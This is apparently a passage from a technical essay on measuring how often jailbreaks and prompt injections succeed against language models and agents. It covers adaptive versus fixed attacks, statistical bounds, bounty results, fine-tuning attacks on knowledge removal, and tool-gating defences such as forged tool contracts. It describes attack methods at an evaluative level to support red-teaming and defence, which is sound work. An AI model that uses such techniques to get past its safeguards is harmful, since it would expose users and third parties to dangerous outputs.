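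Many tests stop too early for such learning to show. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked and defended, for a total of 945 contests. After one round, the success rates against the three defenders were 0%, 0% and 1%. After 15 rounds, they were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. (In their ICML 2026 abstract, Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.) Across all contests, the rate was 0.3% after one round, 5.1% after five, 9.0% after 10 and 11.4% after 15. It was still rising at the 15-round limit, which Jain and colleagues had set to save computing costs.

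Fixed attacks are also limited because people usually found them by attacking a different model. Jain and colleagues saved the messages from 62 successful contests and replayed them unchanged. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the model they had originally worked on, but only 12% of the time against the other two. Testing a new model with a public collection of attacks can therefore make it look safer than it is.

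Some attacks do transfer between models. Messages that had worked against GPT-5.4 succeeded in 72% of replays against Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports a similar pattern among 13 models. The competition involved more than 250,000 attempts, and at least one succeeded against each model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. An evaluator who has to reuse old attacks is therefore better off with ones that worked on the most robust models available.

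Finally, an evaluator who uses one kind of attacker will miss vulnerabilities that attacker is bad at exploiting. GPT-5.4 was the weakest attacker in the benchmark, succeeding in 5% of its contests compared with 17% for Opus 4.6. But in a scenario where the defender plays a merchant in a game, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 8 of 15 contests and Opus 4.6 in none.

Using a variety of attackers can raise the success rate, but the gain varies. Jain and colleagues report that the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. However, the three together had three times as many contests, and no successful input occurred twice, so running the best attacker three times as long might have produced even more. The number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded is a better measure of what variety adds. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single attacker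 succeeded in 9 of the 21 scenarios and all three together in 12. Against Opus 4.6, the best attacker succeeded in 7 and the other two added none. In the study by Li and colleagues, variety helped much more against one defence, DERTA, where the best automated attack succeeded on 35% of requests and the six together on 68%.

### Lower rates on newer models

Newer models resist most automated jailbreaks, but adaptive attacks still do far better than fixed ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested four families of attack on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests, and later tested two of the families on Fable 5.1. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

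| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAIR (on part of the requests) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Tree search, the strongest attack here, develops several lines of rewording at once and drops the unpromising ones. Against Opus 4.8, it succeeded on at least eight times as large a share of requests as the fixed disguises did. Its success rate per attempt was 50 times as high, but a whole tree search counts as one attempt, whereas Franco tried six disguises on every request and each counted separately. The disguises succeeded 80 times in total, which amounts to 1.0% of requests at most, if every success was on a different request.

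Franco's results also show that it is risky to drop an attack because it failed on an earlier model. Persuasion almost never succeeded against Fable 5, but its success rate against Fable 5.1 was within about a percentage point of tree search's. Part of that rise may be due to the attacking model, which Franco had replaced between the two tests. The best attack can also depend on the goal. Tree search had the highest overall rate against Opus 4.8, but on cybersecurity requests it succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 18.5% for PAIR.

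These rates are far below the 90% that Nasr and colleagues reached against most defences. The models and goals were different, but the attacks were also weaker. Franco used published algorithms with a small open-weight model as the attacker, limited the tree search to three steps, and involved no human experts, so the worst case may be far above 8.5%. Franco adds that the judges saw only answers that an earlier scorer had flagged, so any successes the scorer missed were not counted. The judges may also have counted some failures as successes, because nobody has checked a large sample of their verdicts by hand.

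### When to stop searching

A low attack success rate is more informative if the evaluator has tried hard to raise it by using several types of attack, telling the attacker how the defence works, and continuing until the rate levels off.

When the success rate levels off, it may mean only that one run of one method has stopped finding new successes. The search attack that Nasr and colleagues used usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, yet people succeeded in every remaining scenario they attempted. Franco likewise found that most successful tree searches succeeded within the first step or two, and concluded that further steps would bring little. That may be true of this algorithm with this attacking model, but a better test is to restart the search from scratch and then switch to another method. If several different methods, including human red teaming, achieve no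 new goals, the measured rate is probably much closer to the worst case for attackers of that kind.

Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs of a weak search. One that is useful for language models is that an attacker with less access does better than one with more. In the study by Li and colleagues, GCG used the model's weights and had a 2.9% success rate against RR, while PAIR used only text and had a 5.4% success rate. An attacker who has the weights could ignore them and run PAIR, so the lower figure reflects GCG's limitations.

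The other warning sign is an attack that falls short of 100% even after the evaluator removes the limits on it. An attacker who may change an image as much as they like should always be able to fool the classifier, so a failure points to a fault in the attack. Language models have no exact equivalent, but it helps to run the attack without the defence. The search attack succeeded on every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, but on only 75% against GPT-5 Mini. Its 47% against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting is therefore weaker evidence for Spotlighting than it would be if the attack had reached 100% without it. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, though they haven't shown it.

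Li and colleagues say human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, which is probably why most people who develop defences don't use it. Expensive methods matter most when cheap ones find no successful attacks. A cheap test that succeeds is often enough, as with the fixed template, which worked in 30% of scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Which attacker the floor covers

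A developer might object that no real attacker resembles the ones in these studies. Few criminals can recruit 500 people, and a company may suspend an account long before its 800th suspicious query. A defence that fails only against an attacker with unlimited resources may be good enough.

Nasr and colleagues answer that they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. Security researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may rely on attacks needing a lot of computation, as encryption does. But they don't think a defence is comparable to encryption if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

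This answer is useful to someone who wants to know how strong a defence is in itself, but less useful to a company deciding whether to release a product, which needs to know about the attackers it is likely to face. Evaluators can mostly solve this problem by stating which attacker each lower bound covers. Against MetaSecAlign, the measured rate is 5% for someone who copies a public template and 96% for someone with feedback and up to 800 queries. Both rates can be correct, but 96% isn't a lower bound for the attacker who copies a template.

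The stronger attacker is also more realistic than the objection suggests. Half of the successful searches against MetaSecAlign needed 37 queries or fewer, and half of those against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence needed 13 or fewer. Someone who plants instructions on a web page usually can't watch how a stranger's agent reacts, but can often test attacks on their own copy of the same product. The attacks that CAISI helped develop worked on new tasks and in new environments, so testing elsewhere can be enough.

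Other assumptions are more generous to the attacker. When testing filters, Nasr and colleagues let the attacker see the filter's confidence score. That is realistic for Protect AI's filter, which anyone can download, but less so for Google's proprietary Model Armor. Jain and colleagues let the attacker open a fresh session for every attempt. When they made the defender retain earlier rounds and left the attacker's instructions unchanged, the success rate on three scenarios fell from 57% to 31%. The 57% is a reasonable estimate for a service that lets people start new sessions freely, but it isn't a lower bound for one that retains earlier attempts.

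## What failed attacks show, and how to bound the worst case from above

Suppose an evaluator runs an attack on 200 goals and it never succeeds. The floor is then zero, which everyone knew before the test. The 200 failures still carry some information, since an attack that works half the time would almost never fail 200 times in a row. If the true success rate is p and the outcomes are independent, the chance of n failures is (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence limit is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

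$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 200 failures, the limit is 1.5%.

An attacker who can try many times may succeed even if the success rate per try is low. If the true rate were 1.5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries would be 1 − 0.985^100, or 78%. More generally, if the true rate is at the 95% upper limit set by n failures and no successes, an attacker who makes m independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.05^(m/n). To push that probability below 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 times as many failures as the attacker has tries, or roughly 5,800 failures for 100 tries.

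### What the limit covers

The limit applies only to the kind of attacks and goals in the test. If the evaluator used one template throughout, 1.5% is a limit on p(a) for that template. If the evaluator picked attacks at random from a collection, 1.5% is a limit on the collection's average success rate, and the best attack may succeed far more often. Suppose one attack in a hundred works on every goal and the others never work. The average success rate is 1% and V(A) is 100%, but there is a 13% chance that 200 randomly drawn attacks all fail.

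False positives from the judge can make a floor too high, while missed successes make an upper limit too low. If the judge recognises only half of the successes, an upper limit of 1.5% should be 3%. Some zero success rates come entirely from the set-up, as in the shopping-agent study, where cut-off replies produced a zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

More effort per goal makes the upper limit apply to a stronger attack, but doesn't lower it. If an attack fails in a single attempt at each of 200 goals, the limit on ASR@1 is 1.5%. If it fails in all 100 attempts at each goal, the limit is still 1.5%, because the number of goals hasn't changed, but it now applies to ASR@100. Likewise, a tree search counts as one attack, so if it fails on all 200 goals, its success rate is probably below 1.5%. The same limit applies to V(A) if no attack in A is better than the search, but the evaluator has to establish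 that separately.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which measures how readily AI agents assist with illicit tasks, records how much effort attacks take. The evaluators try a list of strategies in turn on each harmful goal and record which one succeeds first, or that none did within the budget. They can then plot the share of goals achieved against the number of strategies tried. If two systems both end at 40%, but one got there after two strategies and the other after ten, the first is easier to break. The study's summary measure, Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, is higher when successes come earlier. A curve that stays at zero for fifty varied strategies is better evidence of resistance than one that stays at zero for two, though only of resistance to strategies like those on the list.

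### Estimating what more testing would find

Software engineers face the same problem with fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A week without a crash can't prove that the program is safe, so Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, instead estimates the chance that the next input will reveal something new.

The method comes from ecology. A biologist who samples insects in a rainforest will find some species many times, some only once, and miss others altogether. The species found once give an idea of how many insects belong to species that the biologist has missed. In fuzzing, each input is an insect, and the behaviour it causes, such as the path it takes through the code, is its species. If f₁ species have appeared exactly once in n inputs, the estimated chance that the next input belongs to a new species is

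$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This is the Good–Turing estimator, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher.

To see why it works, suppose species i has probability pᵢ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n inputs is n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). The chance that it is absent from all n inputs and then appears in the next one is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n. Summing over all species gives

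$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} \;\ge\; \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n} = \mathbb{E}[U],$$

where U is the true chance of meeting a new species. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, which is the safe direction for a ceiling.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if a campaign has exposed no error, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. This holds only if errors count as new species. An input may follow a familiar path through the code and still trigger an error, so the engineer needs a tool that recognises errors as a distinct kind of behaviour.

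The Good–Turing estimator is also useful when some attacks have succeeded. Suppose 40 of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts succeed, exploiting 12 different weaknesses, five of them only once. The rule of three doesn't apply because it requires zero successes. The estimator puts the chance that the next prompt reveals a thirteenth weakness at about 0.5%.

However, an estimate that is too high on average can still fall below the true value in many individual samples. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the estimator to reports from people testing software before its release. In a simulated program with 20 equally common defects, the estimated chance that a user would meet an unseen defect after 25 reports averaged 29.3%, compared with a true average of 27.7%. But the estimate was below the true value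 in 47% of the simulated samples.

More importantly, they point out that the meaning of the estimate depends on who does the sampling. It is the chance that the fuzzer finds something new when a fuzzer generates the inputs, but the same formula estimates the share of users who will encounter a new defect when the reports come from users. Likewise, a zero count from ordinary chatbot traffic is evidence about what ordinary users will encounter, but it provides very little evidence about what a person trying to break the system could find.

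### Why a changing attacker breaks the estimate

The derivation assumes that every input is an independent draw from the same distribution. Many fuzzers violate this assumption because they keep the inputs that reached new code and build later inputs from them. Böhme tested the estimator on one such fuzzer, AFL, using six programs and more than eight months of total running time, and found that the estimator still did reasonably well.

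However, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk when a fuzzer learns from its results. An engineer who stops once the estimate looks low enough might have to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to bring the true risk down to that level. This happens because the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign, which they call adaptive bias. They proposed new estimators to correct for it.

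The estimate can also be too high. Some pieces of code run only if others do, and *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) finds that ignoring these dependencies leads to considerable overestimates. Overestimating is safe for an upper bound, but it wastes time on further testing when there is little left to find.

People who attack language models also learn from their failures. A red teamer whose first 50 prompts fail may have found out which words trigger the filter, so the 51st prompt has a better chance than the first. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, attackers had succeeded in 0.3% of contests after one round and 11.4% after fifteen. If the chance per round had stayed at its initial level, the rate after fifteen rounds would have been about 5% at most. The comparison is rough because the first-round figure comes from about three successes, but it agrees with their finding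 that attackers did much worse without feedback. Correcting for this learning is harder than with a fuzzer, because nobody has a good model of how quickly a skilled person learns.

### The Claude Fable 5 bounty

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with new classifiers, which are separate models that look for signs of hacking and other dangerous uses. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answers instead. The system card distinguishes task-specific jailbreaks, which get the model to complete one hacking task, from universal jailbreaks, which work for most or all hacking tasks.

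Before the launch, Anthropic and Gray Swan offered red teamers rewards for jailbreaks. By June 5, a public competition had received about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. Participants had found two task-specific jailbreaks, both for simpler tasks, but no universal one. They were attacking Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. A smaller private competition used Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded.

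The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15% per submission for the private competition. That is probably too low, because submissions from the same people working on the same tasks aren't independent. If the 2,000 submissions were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the limit would be 3%. Anthropic also notes that participants couldn't use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Identity checks and the short duration limited the number of attempts on Fable 5.

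Other testers worked under different conditions:

| Tester | Target and method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed external partner | Fable 5, single requests, 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful request answered |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5, manual and automated attacks with expert help | Answers to single hacking requests within hours; some multi-step attacks after about two more days |
| Anthropic's automated red teamer | Fable 5, up to 400 turns, with rewinding | 5% of short hacking tasks completed |
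| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, custom software | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, about 20 hours on ransomware | No success |

The first two rows are the most instructive. Both testers had the launch version of the safeguards and tried single hacking requests. Thirty public jailbreaks achieved nothing, but specialists developed one that worked in a few hours. The zero was correct for the public jailbreaks, and it would have been a poor guide to what the specialists could do. (The institute hadn't managed to get complete long attacks reliably, and it warned that its testing time shouldn't serve as a measure of how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models.)

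Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny used several AI agents to write the prompts and published screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak, saying that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic argued that Pliny had talked the model out of its refusals but hadn't defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses.

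The two sides used different success criteria. Pliny may well have succeeded if success means getting any answer the model would normally refuse, but screenshots of general information aren't enough if the answer has to provide meaningful help with a serious attack. Even a genuine jailbreak wouldn't necessarily contradict the bounty result, since SecurityWeek doesn't describe the claimed one as universal. Anthropic's stricter criterion is reasonable for deciding how dangerous the model is, but outsiders have little reason to trust a count of zero if the developer alone decides, after seeing an answer, whether it was harmful enough. It would be better to fix the criterion in advance and have someone else apply it.

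Anthropic made a more modest claim in advance, that it expected the classifiers to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top experts. This claim is useful because an expert team can test it. But it is about how much effort an attack takes, so even if it is true, the worst-case success rate for an attacker with several weeks could still be high.

### Testing with more access than the attacker has

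A long series of failed attacks isn't enough to give an upper estimate of the worst case. One approach is to give the evaluator powers that real attackers lack. If the evaluator's set of attacks, B, contains every attack in the real attackers' set, A, then V(A) can't exceed V(B).

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tried this on 65 models from which researchers had attempted to remove dangerous knowledge of biology. They made 64 of these by applying eight removal methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saving eight versions from each, at different stages of training. Another team had released the remaining model. They compared five attacks that change only the prompt with six that tamper with the model itself. Two of the tampering attacks fine-tune the model (train it further) on biology papers. No fine-tuning run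 took more than 16 training steps.

The measure was accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores about 25%. Some results for the best version from each method are below.

| Removal method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
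| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

With RR, the best prompt attack recovered almost nothing, while tampering recovered nearly all of the lost knowledge. An evaluator who ran only the prompt attacks might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. TAR withstood tampering better than the other methods, but it badly damaged the model's ability to write fluently.

The better of the two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then compared it with attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which the researchers who built the defences hadn't seen, and it did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

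On five models, prompt attacks did better than fine-tuning attacks, even though V(A) can't exceed V(B). The inequality applies to the true worst cases, and the evaluators measured only the best attacks they had tried. The fine-tuning result is a lower bound on V(B), and that bound may be lower than V(A). The same pattern appears for the original model in the table, where prompts reached 75% and tampering reached 71%. An attacker who can fine-tune can also write prompts, so an evaluator should at least take the best result from both kinds of attack.

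The method therefore gives a cautious estimate, not a guaranteed one. The 64 out of 65 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because versions saved during the same training run resemble each other. It is closer to eight or nine separate cases, all based on one small model. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with jailbreaks on nine other versions of the same model, and fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts. Tampering results also helped them predict how well the strongest prompt attack would do. In one comparison, adding these results to a statistical model raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

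The 66% estimate may also be much too high for the RR version if attackers can only send prompts to a model that the developer runs. The method is most informative when fine-tuning fails to recover an ability in a model that otherwise works well, because a prompt is then less likely to recover it.

Switching off the safeguards gives a similar estimate for tasks that need skill, because a jailbreak doesn't make the underlying model more capable. In ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in exploiting known browser vulnerabilities, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 without safeguards scored 40% of the available points. That is a rough ceiling for anyone who jailbreaks Opus 4.8 on these tasks, unless they get more out of the model with better supporting software, as Project Naptime did with GPT-4 Turbo. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 without the extra safeguards,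 scored 78%. That ceiling is too high to be reassuring, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depends on its safeguards.

### Proof for small changes

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers working on image classifiers developed a method called randomised smoothing, which became popular around 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the answer that the classifier gives most often. If the leading answer would win on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, no change to the image smaller than

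$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the system's answer. Here σ is the amount of noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and r is a distance between images. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, r is about 1.2. The system has to estimate p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level, but it holds against every attack within that distance. It doesn't cover an attacker who makes a larger change.

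Maloyan proves a related bound for systems that give a definite decision, such as a filter that allows or blocks a message. Each input has a neighbourhood, for example all the messages that differ from it by at most one character. R_class is the share of inputs for which the decision stays the same throughout the neighbourhood. The bound is

$$V \le 1 - R_{\text{class}}.$$

The bound V ≤ 1 − R_class assumes that the system never gives an undesirable output on an unaltered input, and that the attacker can't move an input outside its neighbourhood. Under these assumptions, a successful attack changes an acceptable decision into an undesirable one within the neighbourhood, so the decision on that input isn't stable. The share of inputs on which the attack succeeds therefore can't exceed 1 − R_class. If the decision is stable for 97% of inputs, V is at most 3%. If the system also gives undesirable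 outputs on 2% of unaltered inputs, the bound rises to 5%.

The proof doesn't depend on V being an average over attacks. An input that is stable throughout its neighbourhood resists every permitted attack, so even an attacker who chooses the best attack for each input can't have a success rate above 1 − R_class. The bound therefore also covers V(A) and V_per goal(A), as long as every attack in A stays within the neighbourhood.

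R_class is hard to find. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10 million ways to replace one token and 50 trillion ways to replace two. An evaluator who tests only some of them may miss the one that changes the decision. The estimate of R_class is then too high and the ceiling too low, so an incomplete search again understates the worst case. A valid ceiling requires checking every neighbour or proving mathematically that the decision can't change.

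Most jailbreaks and prompt injections also change far more than a few tokens. Maloyan says that the bound doesn't cover them and suggests fitting a curve to data from known attacks. That may give useful predictions, but a new kind of attack could exceed them.

### Restrictions built into an agent

Limits on what an agent can do are easier to prove than limits on what a language model will say. An agent without access to a payment tool can't make a payment, however persuasive the prompt.

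CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies this idea to prompt injection. One language model reads the user's request and writes a program of the steps to take. A second model reads untrusted material, such as web pages, but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and checks where each piece of data came from before passing it to a tool. In the apartment example, text hidden in a listing couldn't add a step that emails the user's documents to a stranger. The text might still cause the second model to report too low a price, so the user could end up with the wrong apartment. The guarantee covers forbidden actions but not false information, and it holds only if the software and its rules are correct.

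In *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, Iyer and Babu (2026) examine a simpler restriction from their earlier work. A program called the gate works out which tools lead to the user's goal and shows the agent only the next one. It hides a dangerous tool unless the task needs it and the user has authorised it. Even an agent that obeys every injected instruction can't call a tool it can't see. The success rate for calling a hidden tool is therefore zero whatever the attacker writes, so testers don't need to search for better prompts.

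However, the gate relies on a description of each tool, called a contract, which lists what the tool needs, what it does, its risk and the authorisation it requires. If an attacker supplies a false contract that describes a dangerous tool as completing the user's task in one step, the gate shows that tool to the agent. Iyer and Babu forged contracts this way for eight dangerous tools, and the attack succeeded with all eight. The design stopped attackers from persuading the agent only if nobody could tamper with the contracts.

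### Trying every attack in a closed set

To protect the contracts, Iyer and Babu built a defence called ContractGuard. It rejects contracts without a trusted signature, compares the rest with a trusted copy, and ignores any effect that a tool's contract doesn't declare. They then tested it against every attack in a finite set.

The attacker in their model makes seven choices, such as whether to forge the signature, lower the tool's risk label or remove the need for authorisation. These choices give 256 combinations for each dangerous tool. The task legitimately allowed the use of one of the eight tools, so reaching it didn't count as a successful attack and the search for that tool stopped early. For the other seven, the researchers tried all 256 combinations with three wordings of the injected instruction. No attack succeeded against the full defence, but attacks on all seven tools succeeded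 against weaker versions with only some of the checks.

The seven searches tried all 1,792 combinations without a success, and the simulated system is deterministic, so V(A) is exactly zero for these tools. The same number of failures in a random sample from a larger set would be much weaker evidence. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.17%, and only for the average attack. The simulated agent also obeys every instruction it can carry out, so replacing it with a real model can't make the attacker more successful in this set-up.

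Iyer and Babu also ran two types of contract attack on six real models, and neither succeeded against the full defence in 24 trials per model. Zero successes in 24 trials is, by itself, compatible with a true success rate of up to 12%, so the low upper bound comes from the enumeration and the argument about the obedient agent.

The exhaustive search also exposed a mistake in an earlier version of ContractGuard. An attacker could keep a trusted signature but delete the authorisation requirement, and the original checks didn't detect this. The researchers' hand-written tests hadn't included that attack.

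The guarantee holds only within the model. If an attacker can alter the trusted copies, ContractGuard restores the attacker's version and offers no protection. It also checks a tool's undeclared effects only after the tool has run, so it can stop a false authorisation from unlocking further tools but can't recall an email the first tool has already sent. The gate assesses tools one at a time, so it could miss harm caused by a series of tools that are each safe on their own. None of these attacks is among the 256 combinations, so if one succeeded, V(A) would stay at zero for the tested set but rise for a larger set that included it.

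## Comparing two systems or attacks by their measured rates

A system with a lower measured attack success rate can still be the more vulnerable one. Someone choosing between two models usually has a measured rate for each, say 2% for system X and 20% for system Y, but seldom an upper bound for either. If both rates are valid lower bounds, they establish only that X's worst-case rate is at least 2% and Y's is at least 20%. The worst-case rates could still be 90% for X and 25% for Y, which would make X much more vulnerable.

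Each worst case V equals its floor *f* plus a gap *g*, so

$$V_X - V_Y = (f_X - f_Y) + (g_X - g_Y).$$

X's measured rate is 18 percentage points lower than Y's, so X is safer only if the gap between its measured and true rates is less than 18 points larger than Y's. These gaps can be much larger than 18 points. For example, CAISI's new attacks raised one model's measured rate by 70 points.

A ceiling on X would settle the matter. If a proof or an exhaustive search shows that X's worst case is at most 10%, Y is the weaker system, however large its gap. Without a ceiling, the evaluator has to argue that the gaps are similar, usually because equally strong attackers tested both systems. (Knowing the size of both gaps would also be enough, but then one could simply compare the worst cases.)

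Sending both systems the same prompts doesn't guarantee equally strong attacks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models with identical injected text in two places, the output of a tool and the description that tells the agent what the tool does. Ranking the models by the higher of their two attack success rates, instead of by the rate for tool outputs alone, reversed the order of 15 of the 78 pairs.

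Measured rates also depend on the mix of attacks. Franco's tests of three Claude models, which also appear in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), used persuasion and tree search on all three, but fixed disguises only on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The combined rates for persuasion and tree search were 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. Including the disguises, which almost never worked and made up most of the attempts, would lower Opus 4.8's rate to about 1.6%. Opus 4.8 would then look five times as robust as Fable 5.1 only because it had faced more weak attacks.

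### 392 responses against one

Comparisons between attacks can be misleading even when the target is the same. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a claim by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% against Llama 2 13B Chat for their new attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for the older GCG attack.

Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, such as the temperature. Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses with each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 responses per request. They used a scoring model to select the most promising response, which the judge then evaluated. For GCG, they ran a 500-step search for a string to append to the request, then generated a single response using the final string.

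The 89% is therefore close to an ASR@392, while the 31% is an ASR@1. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other. They suggest a fairer test that would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps worked.

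They then checked whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. They sampled 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests at every setting, using two sizes of Llama 2. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once rose steadily with temperature.

This can happen, in an extreme example, if the model at a low temperature always complies with 20 of the 100 requests and never with the other 80. The success rate is then 20% whether each request gets one response or 49. If a higher temperature gives every request a 20% chance, the rate for one response is still 20%, but almost every request succeeds at least once in 49 responses. The real change was less extreme. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a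 small one, which is enough when there are 49 attempts.

Part of a jailbreak's measured advantage may come simply from asking more times. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, allowing about 50 attempts per request, but their baseline without a jailbreak used only one response. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 31%. The best jailbreak reached 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 requests to this model unmodified, sampled 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0, and measured a success rate of 83%.

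The 83% would be a poor lower bound for harmful behaviour, because many of those 160 requests are harmless and 50 responses give the judge many chances to make a mistake. It works better as a baseline for the jailbreaks, which were tested on the same requests with about as many attempts. The five-point difference from the best jailbreak isn't exact, because the judges differed. Still, anyone who presents a new attack should show that it beats plain resampling with the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N as a stronger baseline.

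If the judge was right, 89% is still a lower bound on the share of these goals achieved by an attacker who can change the temperature and read 392 responses. But the result doesn't show that GCG would do worse with as many attempts, and the order of two attacks can reverse as attempts accumulate. Equal numbers of attempts don't always make a comparison fair, because judges make different errors on different systems. In one study, Claude Haiku had a lower rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge (24% to 40%) but a higher rate under a ChatGPT judge (64% to 36%).

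### The benchmark in the Claude Opus 5 system card

Buyers are more likely to see comparisons like the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, 2026. That comparison uses a prompt-injection benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. Participants in a red-teaming competition looked for attacks in 28 scenarios, and an attack succeeded if it caused an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking private data or deleting files. The benchmark consists of 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they transferred well between models.

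The chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best of the rival models, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for Sol. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 was the most robust model in the test. (It has since reported in a later system card that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model on this benchmark.)

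Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public endpoints, which "may or may not include additional safeguards". The test therefore compared Claude models on their own with products that may have included filters. This difference probably doesn't explain Opus 5's lead, because extra safeguards would normally have helped its rivals.

The origin of the attacks is a bigger problem. Anthropic names only one of the models that participants attacked, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and warns that its result isn't directly comparable because participants attacked it. The same concern applies less strongly to related models. If participants mostly attacked earlier GPT models, their attacks may suit Sol's weaknesses better than Opus 5's, and the reverse may be true if they mostly attacked earlier Claude models.

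An earlier round of the competition, with different scenarios, shows how much the origin of the attacks can matter. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,679 successful attacks on 13 models and ran each attack against all the other models. The 44 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Those that worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. Most of the attacks came from the less robust models, so the collection was a much harsher test for some models than for others. Choosing attacks that transfer well, as Gray Swan did for the newer benchmark, should reduce this problem.

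The ranking at the bottom also changed. When people attacked the models directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro was easily the weakest, with 8.5% of attempts succeeding. Under the collected attacks its rate was 45%, but Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse. Opus 4.5 was the most robust model under both sets of attacks.

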